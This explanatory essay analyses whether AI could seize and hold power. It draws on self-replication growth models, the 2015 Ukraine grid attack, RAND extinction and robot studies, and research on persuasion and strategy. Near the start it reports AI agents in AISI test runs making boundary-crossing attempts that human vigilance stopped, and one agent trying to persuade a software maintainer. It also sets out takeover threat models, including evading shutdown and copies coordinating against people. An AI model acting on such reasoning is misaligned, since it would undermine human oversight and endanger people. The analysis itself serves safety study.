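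The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of it. AISI found that no harm had resulted, but thought that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped them. The agents' motives are unclear. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible within the rules, and AISI couldn't tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

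*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods.

### Finding a flaw, getting in and staying in

To use a flaw in a program, an attacker has to find a target that runs the program, hasn't installed a fix and is reachable over the network. An attacker who gets in then has to keep that access while the owners investigate, reset accounts, restore backups or disconnect machines. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so they can't measure how well a model would keep its access.

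Staying undetected in many systems is much harder than staying undetected in one. If the owners of each system have a 1% chance per day of noticing an intruder, an attacker in one system has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for a month. If those chances are independent, an attacker in a thousand systems has less than one chance in 20,000 of going unnoticed for even one day. One discovery wouldn't necessarily reveal the other intrusions, but it could expose the flaw that the attacker used everywhere, and the software's maker could then send a fix to all its customers.

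A self-copying AI faces the same problem in a form that resembles an epidemic. The average number of new copies that each copy creates is

new copies = attempts before removal × chance of success per attempt

A population of AI copies grows if each copy produces more than one new copy on average, and dies out if that number stays below one. At the 33% success rate of the smaller Qwen model Palisade tested, a copy that got four attempts would produce 1.3 new copies on average. If defenders removed it after two attempts, it would produce only 0.7. Against well-maintained machines with a 1% chance of success, each copy would need more than a hundred attempts for the population to grow. How quickly defenders respond can therefore matter as much as how skilled the model is. Growth also gets harder over time because the easiest targets run out first.

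The new machine also has to be powerful enough to run the model. Palisade ran the smaller Qwen model on an A100, a chip made for data centres. An attacker who controlled a million office computers could cause enormous disruption, but most of those computers couldn't run a leading model. A single break-in, for example to a system that controls physical equipment, might be enough to cause a disaster. But Karnofsky's scenario requires lasting control of expensive machines that their owners want to use.

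### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they can also read their own code and settings, which an outsider may have to guess at. When they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it any more. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones. In November, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

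Defenders may also get the best models first. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking. This delay gives companies some time to fix flaws before criminals can all get a model that finds them, although AISI has since found a narrower gap.

Published research disagrees about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that an experiment by Balassone and colleagues refutes work arguing that advanced AI helps attack more than defence. The experiment found no statistical advantage for attackers when defenders used AI too. Calling this a refutation seems too strong, because failing to detect an advantage doesn't show that there is none. Balassone is also one of Mayoral-Vilches's co-authors, and most of their team work for a company that develops AI for cybersecurity.

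The main reply to the defenders' case is that defence is often held back by the difficulty of fixing flaws rather than finding them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years or decades without a fix that already exists. Some can't stop for an update, some depend on old software, and sometimes the software's maker has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed, and an organisation that updates 99% of its 10,000 machines still has 100 without the update. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. David Chismon of NCSC adds that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's agent that crashes a server has caused the outage it was supposed to prevent, whereas the same mistake does an attacker little harm.

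Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support both sides. By September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave attackers no new abilities, and none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI therefore seems to be making well-maintained software safer while putting organisations that neglect their software at greater risk.

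All of this evidence concerns people using AI against other people. The case for the defenders also assumes that their AIs stay loyal. Karnofsky thinks a takeover would be especially likely to succeed if AIs around the world coordinated against humanity, including most of the AIs that people relied on for help. The AIs guarding our networks would then be working for the attackers. A single AI that escaped into a world full of loyal ones would have a much harder time, because the defenders would have similar skills and far more chips.

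## Control of physical infrastructure

Software now runs much of the machinery that people depend on, including power grids, factories and fleets of driverless cars. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment controlled by computers. An AI that gained control of those computers could do things that stolen money and data wouldn't let it do directly, such as cutting off a city's electricity. But people can get to the equipment and often work it by hand, so an intruder may not be able to keep control for long.

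Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would have to get much better at several things to do so, including gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. An attack on Ukraine's power grid shows that resisting shutdown can be much harder than gaining access.

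### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes the attacks as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts. The attackers were human, and the US government has since attributed the attacks to the Russian state.

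The attackers began with the companies' offices. Staff received emails with Word or Excel files attached, and a message in each file encouraged them to turn on macros, which are small programs inside a document. Doing so installed malicious software called BlackEnergy 3. Investigators saw no sign that the attackers had used a flaw in any program. The first emails may have gone out in May 2014, nineteen months before the blackout, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025).

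The intruders stole passwords from the office network and used them to enter the industrial control system, the computers operators use to monitor the grid and switch its equipment on and off. The connection between the two networks apparently required only a password. SANS and E-ISAC think the intruders could have spent six months or more inside, learning how each company's equipment worked.

The three attacks began within half an hour of each other. Several people working remotely used existing remote-control software to open circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. One company alone lost 30 substations. To slow repairs, the attackers wiped computers, permanently disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduled the servers' backup power to switch off. Thousands of apparently automated calls also tied up one company's call centre so that customers couldn't report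 outages.

The companies switched to manual operation, in which crews work the breakers on site instead of from a control room. The company that lost 30 substations had them back in three hours, and the others restored power within several hours. But about two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, based on interviews in Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and reached only a small share of Ukraine's consumers.

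### From the office network to the repair crews

The attackers had to get through only some layers of the system, but anyone who wanted to control the grid for weeks would have to deal with all of them.

| Layer | What an intruder gains by defeating it | What happened in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Passwords and knowledge of the company | The attackers got in by email |
| Industrial control system | Remote switching of equipment | They opened breakers at more than 50 substations |
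| Safety equipment | The chance to wreck machinery as well as switch it off | They didn't need to defeat it |
| Manual operation | Power that stays off | Crews switched the power back on |
| Repair crews | Damage that lasts | Some equipment was beyond repair, but the grid ran without it |

Safety equipment is meant to stop a machine from destroying itself, whatever commands the control system sends. In a grid, a protective relay opens a breaker when the current gets dangerously high, and on a boiler, a valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Attackers could cause a blackout without defeating the grid's safety equipment, because a blackout only requires opening breakers, which that equipment does anyway. But to blow up a chemical plant, they would first have to disable the safety equipment or feed it false readings, and some of it is mechanical. CISA advises companies to plan for a safe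 shutdown on the assumption that their own control system is working against safe operation.

Manual operation is what makes remote control so hard to keep. Once the staff have disconnected a breaker from the network, nobody can reopen it from another country. How long a blackout lasts then depends mainly on how many people are available to drive round the substations:

hours to restore power = substations × hours per substation / crews

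Suppose an attack opens breakers at 50 substations, and crews have to close them by hand. If each substation takes one crew an hour and a half, including the drive, 25 crews need 50 × 1.5 / 25, or three hours. If the company has cut its crews to five because it normally operates breakers remotely, they need fifteen hours. A nationwide attack wouldn't necessarily take longer to repair than a regional one, since every region has its own crews, but it could if the attack also deprived them of telephones, fuel or passable roads.

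Automation therefore makes a grid more vulnerable in two ways. First, it lets attackers open breakers remotely, which SANS and E-ISAC note made the three companies attractive targets. Second, a company that has been automated for longer may lack people who can close the breakers by hand, although these three still had them.

AI could help an attacker most with the first two layers. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a model has taken over a simulated industrial control system that nobody was defending. The Ukrainian attack required months of study and several skilled people working at once. Enough copies of a capable model could study hundreds of companies at the same time and attack them all in the same half-hour. That could cause a far bigger blackout, but better hacking would do little to keep the power off once the crews had arrived.

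RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has run exercises on a crisis of this kind. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, AI takes control of robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants most wanted the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that withstands attack better, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The last two would help people to recover after an intruder had got in.

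### When people hand over control

The attackers in Ukraine seized control, so the owners tried to take it back as soon as they noticed. Owners can also delegate control to an AI. The AI then doesn't have to break into anything or hide, and the owners supply the electricity, pay for repairs and fix the software when it fails.

Driverless taxis are a clear example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The main argument for letting software drive is that it has fewer accidents. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

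On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on one freeway, and that another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, so the department concluded that the cars were an "imminent hazard" to the people working on the roads. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

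The cars can have a good average safety record and still have a serious problem of this kind. They run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When a human driver strays into a closure, the error is usually that driver's alone, and the next driver may well notice the cones.

The department needed no technical skill to take the cars off the freeways. It changed the terms of a permit, and Waymo complied. This was the second such halt in California in 2026. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California. The Ukrainian companies, by contrast, had to send out crews to undo what the intruders had done.

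The ban worked smoothly partly because of conditions that might not always hold. The failures were easy to see, and one was on video. The department had clear legal authority, and Waymo wanted to keep its permit. The cars had no goal that the ban would interfere with. Waymo also lost little, since it had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas and could keep driving on city streets.

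Stopping the service would do more harm as people delegated more driving to it, even if the software never resisted. By the study's figures, handing driving back to people adds 2.78 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's average ride were five miles long and its passengers travelled the same distance in ordinary cars instead, stopping the whole service would mean about seven more crashes a week. With a thousand times as many rides, it would mean about 7,000, and many people might no longer know how to drive, so a regulator would need a much stronger reason to stop it.

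### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The same example, self-driving cars, appeared that month in a public argument about how far delegation should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show the software is safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all, and that refusing to delegate other life-and-death decisions could become unethical for the same reason.

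Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should have "agency over the future".

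Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei's reply centred on the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, even where bypassing them would be more efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building.

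The two sides seem closer than the headlines suggested, since all of these companies sell products that automate more and more work, and all of their leaders say that people should stay in charge. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it may not last. A country could let AI take over driving, then run its grid, then distribute its medicines, each as a separate task with good safety figures. Nobody would have voted for AI to govern, but it might be very hard to take all of those tasks back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

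For each task, it would help to ask whether people could still do it themselves next week. In 2026 people could still do the driving, but their ability to run the grid depends on whether the power company has kept its crews.

War puts much more pressure on people to delegate. In another February interview, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. If 200 attacking drones arrived over five minutes, a person who had to approve each shot would have a second and a half per drone. An army that insisted on human approval might lose to one that didn't, so both might drop the requirement. A regulator can take taxis off the road without doing much harm, but a government that switched off its automated defences during a war might lose it.

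### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most extreme thing an AI might do with physical infrastructure is to wipe out humanity. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether that is possible. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that no scenario made AI conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

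They examined three threats: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

**Nuclear war.** Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team concluded that even if an AI could launch every one, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everybody or to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

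The team also considered how an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could deliberately include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI could deceive the people making those decisions, for example with false warning signals. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems in the future if safeguards were weak. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by these means.

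**Engineered disease.** Vermeer considers an engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, but a very difficult one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. Communities would also isolate themselves once they knew about the disease, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors in some other way. By then, most of the people who kept its power stations and data centres running would be dead. Vermeer's team could not determine whether an engineered disease was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

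**Deliberate heating.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone because people could move towards the poles. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play. Somebody would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas without international monitors finding out in time.

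From these scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four capabilities would fail. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development on these grounds. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous gases, watch for pandemics and pay for research on AI safety, most of which would be worthwhile anyway.

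The three scenarios require control for very different lengths of time. A nuclear launch might need only minutes of access, but nuclear weapons can't kill everyone. The gases could, but the AI would need to control a large chemical industry, probably for years, while people questioned what the factories were for. An intruder like the ones in Ukraine could not do that, because it would lose control of the plants as soon as the staff stopped cooperating. An AI that people had put in charge of the factories would be much better placed, provided nobody checked what the factories were making.

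The study found no workable plan in the three areas it examined, but that doesn't show that none exists in a fourth. The team noted that an attacker might combine methods. A disease would not need to be as deadly if something else killed the survivors, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Taking control first and killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extinction risks, objected that RAND's team had set the wrong test. Those who take power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI that had gained control of humanity in a similar way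 could then kill people by any method, over any length of time.

If that is right, some of RAND's four requirements become much easier to meet. An AI in power would not have to hide its chemical plants. It could make people keep its machines running until it had replacements for those workers. Remote communities would be less of an obstacle, since it could search for them over decades instead of during the chaos of a pandemic. Only the requirement that the AI aim to cause extinction would be unchanged, because having the power to kill people doesn't mean it would want to.

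But the example leaves out most of what made the Netherlands surrender. German troops had already invaded, German aircraft could have bombed another city the next day, and Germany had soldiers and officials to run the occupation afterward. An AI that had blacked out a country for three hours would have none of this. To match Germany's position, it would need to be able to repeat the damage after people had disconnected the equipment it had used, and it would need people or machines on the ground to enforce its orders. It would also have to keep control for as long as its plan took, while billions of people looked for a way to end it.

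The Observatory's reply therefore doesn't imply that extinction would be easy, but it shifts the concern to whether an AI could gain lasting control. RAND's result is no reassurance about AI takeover, because the team deliberately left out outcomes in which people survive. If a takeover is possible, the chance of eventual extinction depends much more on how long the AI can stay in power and what it wants than on whether a single disease or war could kill everyone.

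### Robots as a route to physical control

An AI that needed to act in the physical world might do so through robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be AI. They count driverless cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoid robots. Millions of robots are already in use, far more than the US government's civilian and military workforce combined. They cite a forecast that shipments of mobile robots will reach 2.8 million by 2030.

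Their main worry is that an attacker could take over large numbers of robots at once. Robots of the same model share software, so a single flaw or malicious update could affect all of them. In one scenario, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of American container shipping, while driverless vehicles block the roads that emergency crews would use. Robots would help an attacker keep control mainly by interfering with the crews' work. In Ukraine, nothing stopped the crews from reaching the substations, but robots could block them or reopen the breakers after they left.

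How much harm a hijacked robot can do depends on what its makers built it to do. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little more than bump into people, while a humanoid robot that can climb stairs, use tools and drive can do most of the harmful things a person can. Vermeer and colleagues therefore consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones, and would give each machine only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires. Limiting computing power is particularly useful because a robot that can't run an advanced model on its own hardware has to receive instructions over a network, and people can cut the connection.

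Another proposal is to limit how robots receive new instructions. For example, a robot might accept updates only when plugged into an authorised charging station, which would stop a hijacker from reprogramming a whole fleet while it was moving around. Because robots have to recharge, owners would also have regular chances to inspect them. But an attacker inside the manufacturer's network could still insert malicious code into the official update. The proposed secure radio link, which would let people take over at any time, has a similar weakness because anyone who stole the right credentials could use it too.

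Vermeer and colleagues admit that most of these limits have drawbacks. Mobility and dexterity make a robot more dangerous if misused, but they are also what customers pay for, and a country that banned them might fall behind its competitors. Bans would also be hard to enforce across millions of machines. They think robots are more likely to help than harm in most settings, and would keep the strictest rules for the most capable robots and the most sensitive places.

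Widespread use of robots could also make it harder to recover from an attack. If robots had taken over much of the repair work, Vermeer and colleagues warn, there might be too few trained people left to restore essential services while nobody trusted the machines. A power company could guard against this by keeping human crews in practice, but it would then lose much of the savings it expected from the robots.

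## What it takes to prevail over organised human opposition

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 lost control within hours because nothing stopped repair crews from reaching the substations. To keep control, they would have had to beat people who knew about the attack and could organise, learn and call for help. The difficulty of winning a war, unlike that of proving a theorem, depends on the opponent. The same is true of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all opposition.

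A simple model of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, shows how much can depend on the other side. If every fighter can aim at every enemy, then

fighting strength = effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

A force of 1,000 facing 10,000 needs fighters a hundred times as effective as the enemy's to be evenly matched. If it persuades 4,000 of the enemy to change sides, it has 5,000 against 6,000, and its fighters need to be only 1.44 times as effective on average. Real wars are much more complicated, but the calculation suggests that winning people over could matter more to an AI than better weapons.

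### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a milestone for this kind of contest. It asks when humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents, and finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" unhelpful because people designed both terms to leave open which abilities matter. The post would watch instead for strategically superhuman agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. At present, that requires at least three skills:

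- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- making robust plans and gathering resources over several years, and changing the plans as circumstances change

The best chief executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills. An agent could have them without being an AGI. Being unable to physically solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, wouldn't matter, because the agent could pay someone to do it.

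One reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, would hardly mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent wouldn't qualify. To qualify, an AI would have to be better at acting, not only at reasoning about what to do, so its resources count too. For example, a brilliant strategist inside a sealed simulation would have no strategic power.

"Strategically superhuman" is therefore closer to a threshold than to a tier. The same model might reach it with control of a large company but not on a laptop. This makes the term more relevant to power than a test score, but harder to use as a warning, because nobody could establish that a model had reached the threshold by testing it alone in a laboratory. The author concedes that the term is as vague as the others.

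Another reader pointed out that the human groups used for comparison will keep improving because they will use AI too, and that people might stay ahead indefinitely. The author agreed this was possible but didn't expect it, since AI systems could use most of the same improvements. Exceptions might include devices that connect a computer directly to a human brain.

### Whether intelligence brings power

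Taken literally, a definition of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's makes whoever is best at achieving their goals the most intelligent. By that standard, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

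Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

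The comparison with height is weaker than it looks. Most physicists have never tried to run a country, so their lack of power may reflect what they want more than what they could do. Patel's point about authority is stronger. An AI can't become president by reasoning alone, because the office depends on what other people accept. But it could influence someone who already holds office, or people could give it authority one task at a time.

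One reader of Patel's essay replied that people need to combine different talents to pursue a large goal, so power goes to whoever is best at directing others. An AI might not need to do that, because it could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social instincts and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate with one another. This turns Patel's argument about groups into a reason for concern. The concern depends on the assumptions that the copies would work well together, which researchers have barely tested, and that they would all have the same goal.

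In a longer list of doubts written for AI Impacts in 2022, Katja Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries and institutions he inherited, so individual intelligence explains very little of it. An AI twice as clever as anyone else wouldn't get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann.

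Grace also argues that other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty, often matter more than cleverness. By one estimate, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI systems might start with none of these advantages. They may have no right to own property or vote, their wages would go to their owners, and people might treat them with suspicion. Grace expects AI to be at least as good as people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating, so the argument concerns how quickly AI could gain power more than whether it could.

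One reply is that people are all roughly equally intelligent, so comparing them is weak evidence about a mind far above the human range. Grace doubts this as well, at least for chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the usual rating scale, while the gap between an amateur and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800. Computers took about four decades to go from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. They crossed the top of the human range much faster in Go. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They expect superintelligence to surpass people in economic and military ability too. However, wars don't offer millions of practice games with a clear winner, as Go does.

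### How far ahead anyone can plan

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the real world is so unpredictable that, beyond some point, extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short tasks with clear feedback, such as writing a program. People could use AI for those tasks, make the long-range decisions themselves, and so compete with an AI that pursued long-range goals of its own.

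A short calculation shows how chaos could limit planning. Suppose that errors in a forecast grow by doubling at regular intervals. Then

planning horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If errors start at 1%, double every two months and make the plan useless when they reach 50%, the planning horizon is 2 × log₂(50), or about 11 months. A planner whose starting error was a thousand times smaller would have a horizon of about 31 months, less than three times as long.

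That supports Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns, but the extra 20 months might still decide a war. In a contest, an AI only has to plan better than its opponents. Grace similarly argues that there may be plenty of room to improve at beating human opponents even where there is little room to improve at the task itself. Long-term power also doesn't always require long-term prediction. A company can save money, make allies and keep its options open without knowing which crisis it will face, and an AI could do the same.

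### Tests of forecasting

The skills listed in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* are hard to test as a whole, but researchers have measured parts of them. Forecasting is the easiest part to score. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, until September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

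A comparison with professionals was much closer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that on questions that ran from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

The bots caught up with the professionals very quickly, then did not pull ahead for two seasons. We would expect this from Barak and Edelman's argument if both teams were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Two seasons are too few to be sure, and the bots may pass the professionals in the next one. Either way, these contests measure only how well someone can predict events. A forecaster who correctly predicts a coup doesn't have to carry it out, and the plotters don't change their plans because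 of the forecast.

Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, describes a University of Michigan study that was closer to business strategy. Felipe Csaszar and two co-authors chose 30 crowdfunding projects that were still raising money. All had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the results. In 870 comparisons, the models predicted which of two projects would raise more. The human competitors were 346 managers and three investors with business-school training.

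The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the winner in nearly four out of five pairs, while the best human result was about three out of five. Adding a human's judgement to the model's made the result worse. This is fairly good evidence that AI can help an investor choose among many proposals. It is weaker evidence that people should leave all such decisions to AI, because 30 projects from one kind of market are a small sample. Choosing a promising company is also only a small part of running one. The crowd of backers wasn't trying to mislead the models, as a rival or an enemy would.

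### A test of running a company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on decisions whose effects build up over time. The models played Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. At first, about 80% of the company's revenue comes from an established battery, and the rest from a new technology that needs years of investment before it pays off. Every year, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition starts to push down sales of the old battery. Bad forecasts or repeated losses can get the player fired.

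Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. They scaled each result from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, then averaged the three. A player who scored 0.9 for profit by relying on the old battery, but 0.3 and 0 on the other two measures, would get 0.4 overall, less than a player who scored 0.6 on all three.

The researchers also had to make sure that the models weren't remembering a published solution. When they asked six models how to win the game Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed advice that matched the teaching materials. They therefore gave the company, its products and its customers invented names. After that, none of the six could give useful advice about the game from memory.

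Models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, beat the average of 249 business students. But newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the students. They made good profits from the old battery and neglected the new one. Telling them to concentrate on the new technology helped only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini spend so much on it that the company lost money, and o3-mini was fired much earlier in the simulation.

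So a model can get better at science questions and worse at a task of this kind. We can't assume that the models of late 2026 have the same weakness, since Allen and McDonald tested models from 2025 and earlier. The students are also an imperfect comparison, because they were taking a course on the dilemma that the simulation presents. And the simulated competitors follow a script, so a player never faces a rival who notices the plan and responds. Dealing with such a rival is the hardest part of strategy against organised opposition.

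### Tests of persuasion

An AI that wanted allies would have to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. The persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person.

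In a much larger set of experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. Persuasiveness therefore depends partly on what developers train a model to do and doesn't rise automatically with intelligence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

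The value of an eight-percentage-point advantage depends on the task. It could easily decide an election, in which a candidate needs only a majority. But suppose an AI had to win over every one of ten officers. If the quiz figures applied and each decision were independent, Claude would succeed about 2% of the time and a human about 0.6%. Both would almost certainly fail, and one officer who reported the plan could warn everyone else.

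Officers would also be much harder to persuade than people taking a quiz, who have little at stake, no rival adviser and few reasons to be suspicious. In AISI's accidental test on the real internet, the agent failed to persuade the software maintainer it approached. One refusal is weak evidence, since a persistent system could approach thousands of people, but each approach would also give someone a chance to report it.

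### Conquerors who were heavily outnumbered

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo collected three cases in which small groups defeated much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec Empire of several million people fell within roughly two years. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took a series of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, gaining control of much of the region's sea trade.

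Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and were a little ahead in strategy and diplomacy. They started with very few resources and little knowledge of the places they conquered, and they sometimes fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, then recruited its survivors. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with a modest lead might also take over a much larger world. Carl Shulman made a similar comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describing the conquistadors as very small bands who overthrew large empires with some advantage in weapons.

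The usual objections are that smallpox had devastated the Aztecs, that most of the soldiers who besieged their capital were local enemies of the empire, and that the Incas had just fought a civil war. After readers pressed the point about disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption.

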